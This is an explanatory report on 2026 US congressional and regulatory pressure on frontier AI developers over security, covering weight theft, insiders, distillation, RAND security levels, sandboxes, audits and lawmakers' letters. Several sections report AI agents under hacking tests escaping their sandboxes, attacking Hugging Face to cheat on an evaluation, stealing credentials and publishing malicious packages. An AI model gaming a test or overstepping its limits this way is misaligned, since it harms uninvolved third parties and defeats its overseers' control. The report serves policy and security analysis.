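# Government pressure on AI developers to strengthen security, compared with voluntary commitments

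## What is being protected, and what kinds of government pressure are there?

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Rivals, criminals and foreign intelligence services all have reasons to want what these companies hold. Another concern arose in 2026, when several companies' models broke into other organisations' computers during testing. Governments want the developers to guard their systems better, and have used measures ranging from letters to binding law. In the United States, where most of the leading developers are based, the federal government has relied mainly on requests that companies can decline. The European Union and some American states have passed laws. Much of the debate is about whether voluntary commitments are enough.

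### Model weights

A current AI model is a neural network, a very long calculation that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. The model weights are the numbers in that calculation. They start out random, and training adjusts them repeatedly, on thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, until the outputs become useful. The weights contain what the model has learned. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up about two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

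Someone who steals a model's weights has a finished product. The thief still needs suitable chips and software to run the model, but running it takes far less computing than training it, and the thief doesn't need the training data, the researchers or most of the budget. The thief also avoids the developer's other safeguards, such as classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers for misuse) and staff who can close an account. Some further training can remove much of the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. The developer cannot recall the copy. It loses value as better models appear, but how fast depends on what the thief wants it for.

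Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. These open-weight models have no secret file to steal, so the question is whether to release them at all, and after what tests. Once a model is released, its developer cannot repair it for everyone, as Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, pointed out in an interview his office published as *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). Anyone who downloads the weights can change them. Open release also helps defenders. When Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, investigated a break-in in July 2026, it first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run on its own machines, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

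### Four security problems

Theft by outsiders is the most familiar problem. Hackers, who may work for a criminal gang or a state, get into a developer's network and copy the weights or other secrets. They can also get in through suppliers. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes how AI agents reportedly got into Anthropic's business systems through third-party software. Outside researchers at a group called Cathedral were using the agents. The agents reached some sales, personnel and IT data, according to AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026), but Anthropic says they did not reach source code or model weights. The episode is evidence that outsiders can get into a leading developer's office systems, but much weaker evidence that they can get into the better-guarded systems where the weights are.

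Insider threat is the risk that someone with legitimate access, such as an employee or contractor, steals, leaks or alters what they can reach. Theft by an insider usually means exfiltration, the unauthorised copying of data out of a protected system. Sabotage may be harder to notice because no data leaves the system. For example, someone with the right access could train a hidden behaviour into a model and replace the original file with the altered one. One defence against both is to give fewer people and programs access to the weights. Anthropic reports in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it has cut the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data.

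Distillation copies a model's abilities without copying its weights. The copier sends the model large numbers of questions, collects the answers and trains another model on them to approximate the original. The copier can do this while posing as an ordinary customer. In a May 2026 letter published by Rep. Latta's office (2026), a bipartisan group of House members cited a White House memorandum and described industrial-scale distillation campaigns, run mainly from China, that use proxy accounts and jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's restrictions). Three US security agencies repeated the accusation in a September 2026 advisory that named six Chinese companies. Locking down a data centre does little to prevent distillation. The relevant defences are checking who the customers are, monitoring for suspicious patterns of use and closing accounts quickly.

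The newest problem is that a developer's own AI agents could harm outsiders. An AI agent is a model that carries out long tasks with tools such as a web browser or a command line. Developers test how well their agents can hack, and they deliberately switch off some safeguards to measure the most that the model can do. The agents are supposed to stay inside a sandbox, a computing environment cut off from real systems. If they get out, they could attack a third party that never agreed to take part in the test. Anthropic now treats this risk, the theft of weights, and the risk that someone turns AI models against Anthropic's own systems as three separate categories.

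### The events that drove the pressure

In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, of seven counts of economic espionage and seven counts of trade secret theft. Ding copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023 while secretly working with two Chinese technology companies, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The pages described Google's AI chips, the networking hardware that links them, and the software that runs thousands of them as one supercomputer. The department does not list model weights among the stolen secrets. A buyer would still have had to build the supercomputer and train a model on it.

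In August the trial judge threw out all seven espionage counts but let the theft counts stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*. The judge found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that the theft would benefit the Chinese government. On 1 September Ding was sentenced to a year in prison less one day, two years of supervised release, nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, Miller (2026) reports in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. Ding is appealing, and the State Department has sanctioned Ding's business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Legislators who still cite the case as proven espionage for China are relying on the counts that the judge threw out.

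In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it withheld from general release because of its hacking ability and offered to about 40 companies for defensive work. A few people in a private online chat group reportedly got access on the day of the announcement, partly because one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, relays Bloomberg's reporting that the group kept using the model, but not for cyberattacks. The Next Web reported that Anthropic said it had no evidence of any effect on its core systems or of access beyond the vendor's environment. The House members who signed the May letter noted that this was not theft of weights. The group could use the model, but Anthropic could in principle cut them off, which it could not have done with a stolen copy.

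The break-in at Hugging Face drew the most attention. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, when the models attacked Hugging Face's live systems to cheat on the test. The main attack began on 8 July 2026 and peaked between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI did not learn that its own agents were responsible until about a week later (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). By then Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion, called in the police and told the public. The agents had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials that Hugging Face's services used. The company found no tampering with the public models and datasets that its users download, but on 16 July it was still checking whether the agents had reached customers' data. OpenAI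 (2026) later reported that the agents had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services.

That disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. After reviewing 141,006 test runs, it announced on 30 July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), that starting in April, Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. One model took credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. Another published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems within about an hour, stole a security company's credentials and used them to get further into its infrastructure. A third compromised a company's web application, concluded that the target was real, and stopped. Two of the three organisations had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them, and Anthropic was still trying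 to reach the third when it published the account.

Anthropic reported a fourth case in September (Muncaster, 2026, *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*). By then the search had grown to about 481 million transcripts, and one outside partner had built all four tests, according to *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026). That partner, Irregular, runs cybersecurity tests for AI companies. It was also running the test in which a Meta model broke into another company's systems, which Meta disclosed on 5 August. Meta gave few details, but Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) cites a report in The Information that the model altered the unnamed company's internal environment.

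None of these accounts describes the theft of a frontier developer's weights. The case for guarding weights rests more on the harm a theft would do, and on the known interest of capable attackers, than on any public example. The lack of an example is only mildly reassuring, because OpenAI took days to notice what its own agents were doing and two of Anthropic's victims never noticed. But weight theft and break-ins like these call for different remedies. Tighter access to weights would not have protected Hugging Face, and Anthropic says its internal security played no part in the incidents it disclosed in July, which took place in a partner's test environment. In Congress, the break-ins have nonetheless become the main argument for acting on AI security in general. When 26 House members, seven of them Republicans, formed an AI safety caucus in November 2026, they gave the OpenAI and Anthropic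 incidents as their reason (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*).

### Forms of pressure, from weakest to strongest

| Form | Who can use it in the United States | If a company refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Letter | Any member of Congress; also federal officials and state attorneys general | No legal penalty; bad publicity, and perhaps a stronger step |
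| Hearing | A committee or subcommittee of Congress | No penalty for declining an invitation; the committee may turn to a subpoena |
| Subpoena | A committee or subcommittee with authority from its chamber; many agencies and attorneys general have their own version | Contempt proceedings or a court order to comply |
| Solicited voluntary commitment | Usually the White House or a federal agency | No legal penalty |
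| Disclosure duty | Congress or a state legislature, by statute | Typically fines, which an agency or attorney general seeks |
| Minimum standard | A legislature, or a regulator acting under a statute | Fines and orders to fix the fault; in some industries, loss of a licence |
| Order to restrict a model | A regulator or court acting under a statute | Heavier fines, or contempt of court |

The ranking is based on how far each form of pressure extends into the way a company runs its security. A voluntary commitment ranks above a subpoena, although a subpoena has more legal force, because a commitment at least concerns what the company does, while a subpoena only obtains documents and testimony.

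A letter may set a deadline, but the deadline is not binding. How much pressure the letter creates depends on who sends it. After the Hugging Face breach, Senator Josh Hawley, who leads a Senate subcommittee, opened an investigation with a letter to OpenAI (ABC News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*, 2026). A subcommittee chair can try to follow a letter with a hearing or a subpoena, which an ordinary member cannot do alone. A group of Republican state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the same breach. That is also only a request, but a company that destroys evidence after receiving one risks penalties in any later lawsuit.

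Lying to a congressional investigation is a crime, so even a voluntary appearance at a hearing carries some legal risk. Defying a subpoena carries more risk, though enforcement is slow. The full House or Senate must normally vote to hold the witness in contempt before the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute, so a company on good terms with the administration has less to fear from prosecution. Congress can also ask a court to order the witness to comply.

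A solicited voluntary commitment is a public promise that a company makes at a government's request. For example, President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 asks developers to let the government test their models' hacking abilities, with access up to 30 days before wider release. A company can legally decline, but if it makes a public promise and breaks it, the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer-protection agency, may claim that it deceived its customers. The company chooses what to promise, however, so it can reduce this risk by keeping the promise vague.

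The distinction between a disclosure duty and a minimum standard matters most for judging new laws. A disclosure duty obliges a company to publish or report its security practices or incidents, but does not set a level of security. For example, a developer that truthfully reported that 500 employees can copy its weights would fully meet a disclosure duty, but would break a minimum standard that allowed only 50 people such access. Some laws sit in between and penalise a company for departing from its own published plan, but the company still decides how demanding the plan is. Legislators often ask for disclosure duties and minimum standards together. In a letter about the Meta incident, Sen. Blunt Rochester's office (2026) called for “federal testing standards, containment requirements, and disclosure obligations”. The first two would normally be minimum standards.

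Disclosure changes a company's behaviour only if customers, investors or officials react to what they read, and a detailed account of its defences may help attackers. A minimum standard requires a regulator that knows what to demand and can update the standard as attacks change.

An order to restrict a model is the strongest form of pressure, because it can stop a company from selling or running its product. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Lieu and the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced in the summer of 2026, would prepare for such orders by requiring developers to keep the ability to shut down, slow or suspend their models. Lieu wants either the company or the government to be able to turn off a dangerous model. This would work only on copies the developer controls, not on stolen weights, and the bill as drafted does not cover open-weight models.

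## What security practices are being proposed?

Most proposals for protecting frontier AI use a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American non-profit research organisation RAND. The scale runs from security level 1 (SL1), which should stop amateurs, to security level 5 (SL5), which might stop the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. The practices range from ordinary ones, such as two-factor login, to data centres built like the rooms where intelligence agencies handle secrets. The strictest practices would change AI researchers' daily work.

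### RAND's security levels

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including security staff from frontier developers and government specialists. They listed 38 methods of stealing model weights, among them password guessing, bribery and armed break-ins. They used the experts' views to score how feasible each method would be for five categories of attacker, graded by resources and skill. Each category has a matching security level, and a defence belongs to the lowest level whose attackers could feasibly use the method it blocks.

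| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Two-factor login, access logs, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, tracking of every copy, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, terrorist groups and insiders | Far fewer people with access, restricted ways of using the weights, an insider threat programme, two independent layers of defence |
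| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on outgoing data, encryption of weights in use, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, protection equal to that for top secret material, eight independent layers |

Each level includes the defences of the levels below it. SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks for a company at that level. RAND is more cautious about SL5 than about the other levels. It says a system at SL1 to SL4 “can likely thwart” its attackers, while one at SL5 “could plausibly be claimed” to do so.

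The levels describe a result, and adopting the listed measures does not guarantee it. A company could adopt nearly all of them and still have its weights stolen because someone left a copy on a poorly protected server. RAND calls the lists “neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime”. Its experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed widely about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off any attacker, and others thought no system could do much to hinder a state that made the theft a top priority. A company's claim to have reached SL4 or SL5 therefore depends partly on judgement.

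### Progress since 2024

In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible, and expected companies to need help from the national security agencies to reach it. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, is trying to make it possible by 2028 or 2029. It wants a developer to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the group's first draft standard, and security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to it. The draft assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. It concentrates on things that take years to arrange, such as buildings and chips, and leaves many other controls for later versions.

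RAND has since become more optimistic about securing facilities that only run models that are already trained. *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (RAND, August 2026) says companies could build such facilities to SL5 now with proven technology. Training and research are harder to protect because many people and programs need to work closely with the weights. RAND recommends the facilities for national security and emergency response, where customers may accept the inconvenience. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who led the 2024 report, proposes a national effort to reach the top level.

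The federal government is writing guidance too. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets technical standards, and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) works with AI companies. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a joint NIST and CAISI draft published in July 2026, covers threats to the computers, networks and storage in AI data centres. Private companies do not have to follow it. The draft does not cover buildings, power and cooling, suppliers or staff, which NIST is leaving to related work. For a workshop that month, NIST (2026) scheduled talks on a RAND standard for SL3, the SL5 draft and a CAISI framework for whole data centres. NIST was also preparing broader guidance on AI and cybersecurity for release in the summer, according to Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026).

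Outsiders mostly have to guess which level the leading developers have reached. Thiergart (2025) estimated in *Security*, a talk given in May, that most were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, while a few had started on SL4 and some were much further behind. The essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes them as “broadly equivalent” to SL3 by spring 2026, with some SL4 measures in place. Both are personal estimates. According to an older forum post, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, Google DeepMind said it had implemented SL2 but published no evidence for this. If the SL3 estimate is right, the leading companies can probably keep out criminals but not a determined state.

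### Who can reach the weights

To limit access to the weights, a company first needs to know where they are. Thiergart said in 2025 that researchers still sometimes kept weights on their own machines, including laptops. At SL2 a company moves all copies to servers it monitors, and at SL3 it sharply reduces the number of people who can reach them. Reducing that number protects against dishonest employees and outsiders who steal an employee's login, because fewer logins give access to the weights. Some of RAND's experts said the weights could not be secure unless the number fell to the low tens, while others thought a cut that deep unnecessary, impractical or not worthwhile.

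The drawback is that researchers have to wait for someone else to run their experiments. A restricted interface can reduce the wait by letting researchers send the model questions or run approved experiments without being able to copy its weights. Thiergart and colleagues propose a strict version for SL5. The most sensitive weights would sit in a "weight enclave", a separate part of an isolated network, where computers would run only code that the company had tested and digitally signed. Researchers, who now often write code and run it directly, would have to finish it elsewhere and wait for approval before it could run in the enclave.

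Requiring approval from two people prevents one employee, or someone using one stolen account, from acting alone. Software might block transfers of model weights until a second authorised person approves. A company can also split an encryption key between two people so that neither can unlock the weights without the other. Anthropic listed two-party authorisation among its security measures in May 2025. The rule does not stop two people who conspire, and it achieves little if the second person approves every request without reading it. It also slows repairs when a system fails at night, so companies need an emergency procedure, which attackers may try to exploit.

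Staff vetting is meant to keep likely thieves and foreign agents out of sensitive jobs, and monitoring is meant to catch those who get through. Thiergart and colleagues propose sorting staff into five tiers. People in the lowest tier get basic checks, while for the top two tiers the company interviews candidates and their references. People in the top tier also accept restrictions after they leave and close monitoring of their work on the most sensitive systems. RAND's SL4 adds occasional tests of employees' integrity and vetting of investors and others with influence over the company.

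Private vetting is weak against states because a company cannot search intelligence files for an applicant's links to a foreign intelligence service. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting can be good enough without government help. Thiergart argues that using government security clearances would also be difficult, because the process is too slow for AI companies and many of their technical staff are not US citizens. Thiergart also thinks that the intelligence agencies' practice of telling each person only what they need to know would reduce productivity too much. Monitoring intrudes on employees' privacy, and a company that overdoes it may lose people to a competitor that does not. Guo and Tomlinson add that AI agents are now insiders too, since they can act on their own inside a company's systems. Interviews and reference checks don't work for agents, so a company has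 to rely on limiting and monitoring what they do.

### Encryption while the model is running

Encryption can protect model weights in storage and in transit, but a chip has to decrypt them before it can use them. Someone who controls the machine at that moment may be able to copy them from its memory. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this. The AI chip decrypts the weights only in its own protected memory, which the rest of the computer cannot read. Before the chip receives the key, it sends a signed record of its identity and the software it is running. If the record does not match what the developer expects, the developer withholds the key.

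Confidential computing protects against hackers who have taken over a server and against dishonest administrators at a cloud company. RAND includes it in SL4. Its experts agreed overwhelmingly that it was the right next step, although it was not ready for production use in mid-2024. The protection still had gaps in 2026. Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the computer's main processor to help isolate their memory, according to Thiergart and colleagues, and commercial designs are not intended to resist physical attacks on the chip. An attacker might also combine several permitted operations to leak data that none of them would leak alone. Chipmakers need years to change their designs, so developers have to press for the features long before they need them.

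### Limits on outgoing data

A model's weights are a very large file, while its answers are small. A company can therefore limit how fast data leaves the systems that hold the weights, so that answers get out but a full copy of the weights would take a very long time. At SL4 the limit is in hardware, so a hacker who controls the software cannot raise it. Anthropic was already limiting outgoing data in May 2025 to defend against attackers other than states. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes Anthropic's limits as network-level, which falls short of the hardware limits in SL4.

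Suppose the weights take up one terabyte, which is 8 trillion bits, and a thief can use the whole connection. Copying them out takes about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits a second, 22 hours at 100 megabits a second, and 93 days at 1 megabit a second. No security team can count on noticing and stopping a theft within 13 minutes, but it has many chances to do so over 93 days, and the developer may have a better model by the time the thief finishes. The bandwidth cap works even if nobody notices the theft at first, which is why Thiergart and colleagues treat it as a backstop for when other defences fail.

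The times depend on several assumptions. A two-terabyte model would take twice as long. A thief who stored each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 would need a quarter of the time, at some loss of quality. If ten data centres each held a copy and had their own limit of 1 megabit per second, a thief with access to all ten could take a different tenth of the file from each and finish in about nine days.

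The cap must also leave room for legitimate use. One megabit a second can carry roughly 20,000 words of plain text each second, which is plenty for a research team reading results. A public service that sends ten words a second to each of 100,000 users needs nearly 50 megabits a second, and a thief who could use all of that capacity could take one terabyte in about two days. RAND's experts disagreed strongly about output limits. Some considered them an extremely useful defence that need not disrupt normal work, and others thought them both ineffective and very disruptive. Both views can be right for different systems, since the limit suits internal research much better than a popular public product. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal assumes the weights are much larger than the output the company needs to send, and that other companies need different controls.

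Limits also make it harder to train one model across several data centres, because the sites have to exchange large amounts of data. The SL5 draft requires any transfer above the limit to travel on encrypted drives, which might rule out such training. Limits do not stop someone from walking out with a drive, or prevent distillation, which uses the answers that the system is supposed to send. They also give little protection to research secrets. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, which applies the same approach to the ideas behind a model, points out that a thief can learn some of those ideas from a short conversation or a glance at a screen.

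### Suppliers and buildings

An attacker who cannot break into a developer may still get in through something the developer buys or downloads. Guo and Tomlinson report that in December 2022 someone attacked PyTorch, a free software library for building AI models, through a malicious component it depended on. The basic defence is to list every supplier, check the security of the important ones and inspect what they deliver. RAND's levels become steadily stricter, and at SL5 a company accepts only hardware and software that it made itself or got from an extremely reliable source.

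Simple checks stop criminals who plant malicious code in public software, but stopping a state that alters a chip during manufacture is much harder. Thiergart and colleagues propose X-raying and electrically testing critical parts, and putting two encryption devices from different manufacturers in series on each link between sites, so that a flaw in one does not expose the data. These measures would mean fewer suppliers and longer waits for chips that are already scarce. Training data also needs checking, since an attacker can plant text or images that give a model a hidden behaviour. The draft would hold all outside data in a separate area until the company has screened it, but acknowledges that current screening does not work well against skilled attackers.

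Physical security begins with guards, locks and visitor logs at SL2. SL3 adds searches for intruders and hidden devices. For SL5, Thiergart and colleagues borrow from the rules for rooms where American intelligence agencies handle their most sensitive secrets. People would enter through double doors that let one person in at a time, and two authorised people would have to be present whenever anyone was inside. The rooms would have no wireless devices and normally no windows. Shielding would stop spies from reconstructing data from computers' faint radio signals.

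Buildings are hard to change once built, so developers would have to make these choices years before they need the protection. Any office connected to the isolated network would have to meet the same rules, which would end remote work for many researchers. Thiergart doubts that frontier engineers would agree to move to remote data centres, so the draft allows secure offices in cities such as San Francisco. In October 2026 Anthropic added physical security to its published goals because it is building more of its own data centres, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*.

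### Isolated test environments

Sandboxes became a more urgent subject after the break-ins of summer 2026. A sandbox is usually a virtual machine (a simulated computer with limited permissions) that holds copies of the websites or software the test requires. It protects outsiders from the agent and the developer from any harmful code the agent runs.

Guo and Tomlinson warn that attackers can sometimes break out of a virtual machine through a flaw in the software that runs it, and a capable agent might do the same. Physically separate computers with no internet connection are safer. The SL5 draft would have experiments written by AI models run in confined machines outside the weight enclaves, so an agent that escaped from one would still not have reached the weights. Thiergart and colleagues leave to later versions the defences specifically against misaligned AI, meaning models that pursue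 goals their developers did not intend. Isolation makes tests less realistic, because an agent that can use only copied websites may behave differently on the real internet. Staff must also spend time copying in everything a test needs.

A company can isolate its whole research operation in the same way, and Anthropic has tried this on a small scale. In May 2026 it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within the next year or two. By October it had built prototypes that ran real workloads, to measure the loss of productivity, and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It had done little on the corresponding physical security. Anthropic has not published the productivity results, which would help show whether the loss under SL5 is acceptable.

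### Outside tests and incident notification

In a penetration test, a company hires people to attack it and report what they find. Starting at SL2, RAND includes outside reviews and rewards for members of the public who report flaws. At SL3, a well-funded, elite outside team sees the company's designs and code and simulates both insider and external attacks. At SL4, people and automated tools repeatedly try to steal the weights, and the testers need experience with intelligence agencies. Withstanding an attack by ordinary consultants is weak evidence that a company could withstand one by a state. The company has to pay for the team and for fixing the flaws it finds, and it has to trust outsiders with knowledge of its weaknesses. If it limits the test to systems it already thinks are safe, the result will overstate its security.

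Incident notification means telling a government agency, affected organisations or other developers when something goes wrong. RAND includes incident reporting in SL2. Reporting can help other companies look for the same attacker and help a government prepare for misuse of a stolen model, though it does not stop the original attack. A good rule must define which events count, who must be told and how soon. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a proposal for legislation, would count the theft or malicious alteration of a powerful model's weights as a critical safety incident. Some laws already require such reports.

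Companies have reasons to delay reporting a security incident. Early reports are often wrong, writing them takes people away from stopping the attack, and they can lead to lawsuits. A short deadline for a brief first notice, followed by a fuller report, reduces these problems. Notification also depends on good monitoring, because a deadline does not help if the company has not noticed the incident, as happened to OpenAI with the Hugging Face break-in.

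### Independent audits

Outsiders usually cannot tell whether a company follows any of these practices. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, proposes regular audits, modelled partly on financial audits. Independent experts would check whether a developer's claims about safety and security are true, and judge its practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. Unlike a penetration test, an audit would cover the whole organisation, including how managers make decisions and how staff use unreleased models.

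The auditors would need confidential information from sources such as the internal workings of models, records of how the company trains them and uses its computing power, and interviews with staff. The company could show the most sensitive items to a few auditors on its own premises. The public would get a summary, while the board and sometimes a regulator would get the full report. Brundage and colleagues argue that public disclosure is not enough, because many details should stay secret and require expertise to interpret.

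Brundage and colleagues define four assurance levels, which measure how much confidence an audit deserves and are separate from RAND's five levels. At level 1, the best that AI companies have today, auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all frontier developers and want the most advanced companies to reach level 2 soon, which would give auditors deeper access and a fuller look at the organisation. At level 4, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. Neither level 3 nor level 4 is feasible yet, so for now even a good audit might miss something a company set out to hide.

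Auditors also have a conflict of interest if the company they judge can hire and dismiss them. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and the industry. A separate body would supervise the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. Findings would expire when the company changed its systems significantly, since a conclusion can become misleading within days. There are not yet enough qualified auditors, and a rushed expansion could produce firms that audit only superficially. Audits also conflict with reducing access, since every auditor who can see the security plans is another person an attacker can target.

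An audit can also confirm little if a developer promises only "appropriate" security, because the auditor has nothing definite to check. RAND did not write its levels as a standard for auditors, so the detailed SL3 and data centre standards now in preparation could make audits much more useful. RAND has outlined four ways to organise the checking of AI security: a government could enforce standards on high-risk developers, a government could approve developers that want to sell to federal agencies, an industry group could certify its members, or companies could regulate themselves with government help on standards and threat intelligence. The same audit could be used in any of these arrangements, but failing it would necessarily break the law only in the first.

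### AI as critical infrastructure

Governments give special attention to services whose failure would do wide damage, such as electricity, water and banking. In the United States, each of these critical infrastructure sectors has a lead federal agency that shares information about threats and helps companies prepare. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), an advocacy group, proposes adding AI to these sectors, with new channels for sharing information and more research on security. It argues that attackers could take AI services offline, or spread malicious code through them while they still appeared to work. Many of the weaknesses involve several companies and their suppliers, so no single company can fix them.

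The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) gives a related reason to treat AI separately. The data centres that train frontier models hold an unprecedented concentration of value, which attracts capable states and skilled insiders. Ordinary standards may not be strict enough for these sites. However, many AI companies arguably already belong to the information technology sector, and a new category could add meetings and paperwork without adding protection.

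Designation would not by itself require a developer to adopt any of the practices described here. The binding security rules for electricity companies, for example, come from separate laws. Designation would mainly give AI companies better warning of attacks and a regular contact in government. That would help against criminals and even more against states, whose methods intelligence agencies know best, but it would probably not be enough to stop those states. RAND noted in 2024 that, according to American intelligence, several foreign agencies could already penetrate and disrupt various kinds of US critical infrastructure.

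## What have members of Congress asked companies, and what answers did they get?

In 2026 members of Congress sent AI companies more than 70 numbered questions about security. In April two senators asked nine companies how they would stop China from stealing model weights. After the Hugging Face break-in, most questions were about AI agents that had escaped their tests. OpenAI and Anthropic gave written answers to one set of questions from a congressman, who called both answers insufficient. As a member of the minority party, he had no power to compel better ones.

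### Letters before 2026

In April 2023 Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat who then chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to the heads of several AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. He asked how the companies kept intruders out of their systems and models, how they watched for breaches and whether outsiders tested their products. Three months later several of the companies made public security promises, but the White House had negotiated these, so they are weak evidence that Warner's letters changed anything.

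In July 2024 a group of senators asked OpenAI about its safety measures and employment practices, with answers due by 13 August, according to CryptoSlate's *US lawmakers demand clarity on OpenAI safety practices in joint letter*. The 2026 letters were more specific. Some asked for numbers, dates and documents, so a company could not answer them with only a general description of its policies.

| Date in 2026 | From | To | Request | Answer due |
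|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 April | Senators Grassley and Banks (Republicans) | Nine companies | Nine questions on theft and insiders | 26 May |
| 31 July | Representatives Ogles (Republican) and Ramirez (Democrat) | OpenAI | A briefing | No date set |
| 10 August | Representative Casar and 28 other Democrats | OpenAI | Logs of the break-in and answers to 23 questions | 24 August |
| 10 August | Representative Casar and 21 other Democrats | Anthropic | Logs of three incidents and answers to 17 questions | 24 August |
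| 9 September | Senator Blumenthal (Democrat) | OpenAI | Seven questions on escaped agents and outside investigators | 24 September |
| 9 September | Senator Hawley (Republican) | OpenAI | Answers to 16 questions, and internal documents | 1 October |
| 10 September | Senator Van Hollen (Democrat) | OpenAI | Information for federal cybersecurity agencies | Immediately |
| About 1 October | Representative Khanna (Democrat) | Five companies | Data on attempts to steal weights | Unclear |

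### The Grassley and Banks letters

The Senate Judiciary Committee, chaired by Chuck Grassley of Iowa, held a hearing on Chinese theft of American technology a week before the letters. Much of the recent evidence was about distillation. Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University, testified that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all reported distillation by Chinese companies. In the most detailed report, Anthropic counted more than 16 million interactions from over 24,000 accounts. OpenAI had also written to members of the House committee on China in February, accusing the Chinese company DeepSeek of distillation, according to Nextgov's *House panels probe Airbnb, Anysphere over use of Chinese AI models* (2026). Companies readily tell Congress about distillation because they are its victims and reporting it does not expose a flaw in how they guard their weights.

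Grassley and Jim Banks of Indiana asked about the model weights themselves. They wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and two smaller companies, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab. They cited the conviction of former Google engineer Linwei Ding, but four months later the judge threw out the espionage counts. The full text is in *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector* (2026), from Banks's office.

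The senators asked each company nine questions. They asked how it vets and monitors people with privileged access, and which insider weaknesses it thinks all frontier companies share. They asked how many people can access the weights, directly or indirectly, and how that number has changed. In two questions about Chinese citizens, they asked how many the company employs, how many of those can access the weights, and which jobs Chinese citizens may not hold. They also asked whether the company can stop Chinese thieves, when it would tell the government about a theft, and what help it wants.

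The question about how many people have access may be the most useful. A company can answer it with a number, and outsiders can compare that number with the low tens that some of RAND's experts thought necessary. But the company would have to define "indirect" access, because an engineer who cannot open the file but can change the software that loads it may be just as dangerous as someone who can copy it.

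The senators also asked each company whether it could "robustly secure" its weights against Chinese attackers. If the leading companies are at about SL3, their honest answer would probably be no. Few companies would want to say so in a public letter, because it might discourage customers and encourage attackers. But a confident yes could embarrass the company after a breach.

The senators asked what a company would tell the government if it suspected that a foreign actor had copied its weights. They asked any company without a policy to say so and explain why. They asked the same about a model that tried to copy out its own weights, send sensitive information to China or otherwise act against its operator's wishes in a way that threatened national security. They wrote this less than three months before the public learned of the Hugging Face break-in. The question about models is good but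 narrow, because a company could decide that an attack on another private business did not threaten national security, so its policy did not apply.

Grassley and Banks requested written answers but did not ask the companies to publish them, so a company could answer in full without telling the public anything. Keeping answers private is reasonable for details of vetting or network design, which would help a thief. But companies could publish whether they have a notification policy and roughly how many people can access the weights with little risk to security.

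Former officials offered one answer to the last question, about what help companies want from the government. At a House Intelligence Committee hearing on 21 July, they said the intelligence agencies should devote more resources to protecting AI companies from foreign spies, according to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026).

### Questions about nationality

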